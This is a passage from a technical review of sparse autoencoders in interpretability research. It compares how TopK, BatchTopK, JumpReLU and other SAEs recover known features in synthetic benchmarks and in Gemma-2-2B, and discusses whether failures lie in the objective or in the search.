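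An older approach built discrete features into the network. According to Quirke and colleagues, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) added *codebooks* to a network's layers and fine-tuned the network to work with them. A codebook is a list of vectors, called codes. The layer passes on only the sum of the few codes closest in direction to its activation, so anyone can read the active codes directly. The codes were highly interpretable and could steer the model's behaviour, but they describe the modified network, and the original may have used different features.

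### Tests with known features

O'Neill and colleagues had only twice as many features as dimensions in their main experiments, a much lower ratio than researchers use in practice. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions. An average of 20 features were active at once, each independently of the others. Each SAE had 3,200 units and a target of 20 active units, matching the true values. The table shows how many features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with at least one learned direction, first when all features were equally common and then when their frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000.

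| Type of SAE | Equal frequencies | Unequal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka (nested dictionaries of several sizes) | almost none | 7–9% |

When the features occurred equally often, the three SAEs that found almost none of them still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction doesn't show that an SAE has found the features.

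The objective can't be the cause of the BatchTopK result. The true codes use 20 features on average and reconstruct the activations exactly, so the true dictionary can explain 100% of the variance at the same sparsity. The remaining candidates are the encoder and the search. The search seems more likely, because the TopK SAE found the right directions with the same kind of encoder, apart from its selection rule. An easy check would be to copy the TopK SAE's weights into a BatchTopK SAE and compute the loss. The main results don't include this comparison or any other score for the true dictionary.

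The TopK result is encouraging for feature extraction because the SAE found the feature directions with 20 active features, while most polynomial-time guarantees for dictionary learning stop near √m, which is 10 in this layer. However, basis pursuit might well return wrong codes even with the true dictionary. The compressed sensing formula k log(d/k) puts the required number of dimensions at 101 even with a constant of 1, and the layer has 100.

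When features had unequal frequencies, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance and found mainly the most common features. In this setup, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all feature activity, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%, so learning the remaining 57% would hardly lower the loss. The true dictionary still has the best possible score if the codes are right, but rare features improve the score so little that gradient descent may not learn them in any reasonable time. With a one-layer encoder, adding units for rare features might even raise the loss, because each unit sometimes fires by mistake. Scoring the true dictionary with a trained encoder would test this.

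Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, gives an example where lower loss goes with worse recovery. He trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and it represented 22 of them. He then trained TopK SAEs with 128 units on its activations and counted how many of the 22 features had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9, averaging over three runs.

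| Units allowed per input | Squared error | Features matched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

Only about one of the 22 features is active on a typical input, so allowing even four active units is more than enough. If eight or more can be active, any dictionary whose non-negative combinations reach every activation can have zero reconstruction error, so the error can't favor the true dictionary over the others. This is because any eight-dimensional activation that is a non-negative combination of the units is also a non-negative combination of at most eight of them. The objective fails here because the sparsity limit is too loose. In real layers nobody knows how many features are active, so researchers can easily set the limit too loosely there too.

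The ‖z‖₁ penalty in SAEs also makes all strengths too small. Bal kept the same active units and adjusted only their strengths to minimise the squared error. The strengths rose by 22.5% on average and the error fell by 91%. The same adjustment hardly changed the average strength in a TopK SAE. A better search wouldn't correct the small strengths, because the penalty itself favours them.

Bal's main experiment separates errors in the dictionary from errors in the codes. He presented each feature on its own and checked whether the matching unit fired. In the SAE with four active units, two of the 22 matching units never did, although their directions were almost perfect. In the SAE with 13 active units, 17 of the 22 never fired. In his abstract, Bal describes this as up to 77% of recovered features being inert. That overstates the result, because the 17 include poor matches and he names only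 one with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

He later repeated the experiment with a fully reproducible training procedure. The results for the better SAE stayed the same. In the other SAE, 18 of the 22 features (82%, up from about 11%) now had a match above 0.9, and three of those matches were inert. Because this change is so large, the figures for 13 active units need independent confirmation.

The two inert matches in the better SAE are partly an artifact of Bal's matching method, which ignored sign. Some pairs of features have opposite directions in the network, v and −v. A unit with direction v counted as a match for both features, but its ReLU lets it fire for only one of them. The SAE may have another unit near −v that a signed comparison would have found.

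Zhu and colleagues propose AbsTopK, an encoder that keeps the entries with the largest absolute values, whether positive or negative. A single unit can then represent both ends of a scale, such as male and female. However, AbsTopK could also merge two unrelated features into one unit if they form one of Bal's opposite pairs.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, uses a stricter measure. It pairs every feature with a different unit and averages the pairs' similarities, so one unit can't count twice. It also measures how many units track a unique feature and how accurately they classify whether that feature is active. The similarity still ignores the sign, so the classification score is also needed to detect a unit that never fires for its feature.

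Tang and colleagues' example of almost zero loss without a single correct direction comes from their Linear Representation Bench, whose activations follow x = Wz exactly. The objective is at fault in that example, because loss can't go below zero, so the true dictionary's loss could be only slightly lower. Feature anchoring changes the objective and also guides the search, so either could explain its small gain.

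### Trained networks and repeated runs

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores on real activations depend on learning the right directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 units on layer 12 of the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE stayed at or near its random starting values. They fixed the decoder directions in one version, kept them at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting directions in another, and fixed the encoder weights in a third.

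| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few units | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The layer has 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. If the starting directions are evenly spread, even the closest one can only move far enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.67 with a typical true feature, below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues required to count a feature as recovered on synthetic data. An SAE can therefore score well on these measures without having recovered the features by that standard. According to Shi and colleagues, an SAE can also score well while splitting one of the network's features into several units.

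Korznikov and colleagues noticed that the loss of an ordinary SAE levels off while its directions are still close to their starting points. They suspect that training mostly makes small adjustments to random directions, which would be a failure of search. But if very different dictionaries have nearly the same loss, the objective is also too weak to guide the search. The experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations, because nobody can compute the loss of Gemma's true dictionary.

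Comparing runs of the same SAE from several random starts gives some information even when the true dictionary is unknown. In Bal's toy model, where the true features were known, all three runs with four active units agreed because each found all 22 features. Chen and colleagues had no known features against which to check their repeated runs on the language model Qwen.

When two runs end with different dictionaries, comparing their losses on new data helps explain why. If one loss is clearly lower, the search failed in the other run, whatever the true features are. If the losses are the same, the objective may not distinguish between the dictionaries, or both runs may be stuck at equally poor solutions. Agreement between runs is harder to interpret, since a perfect optimiser would find the merged dictionary for "dog" and "animal" from every starting point.
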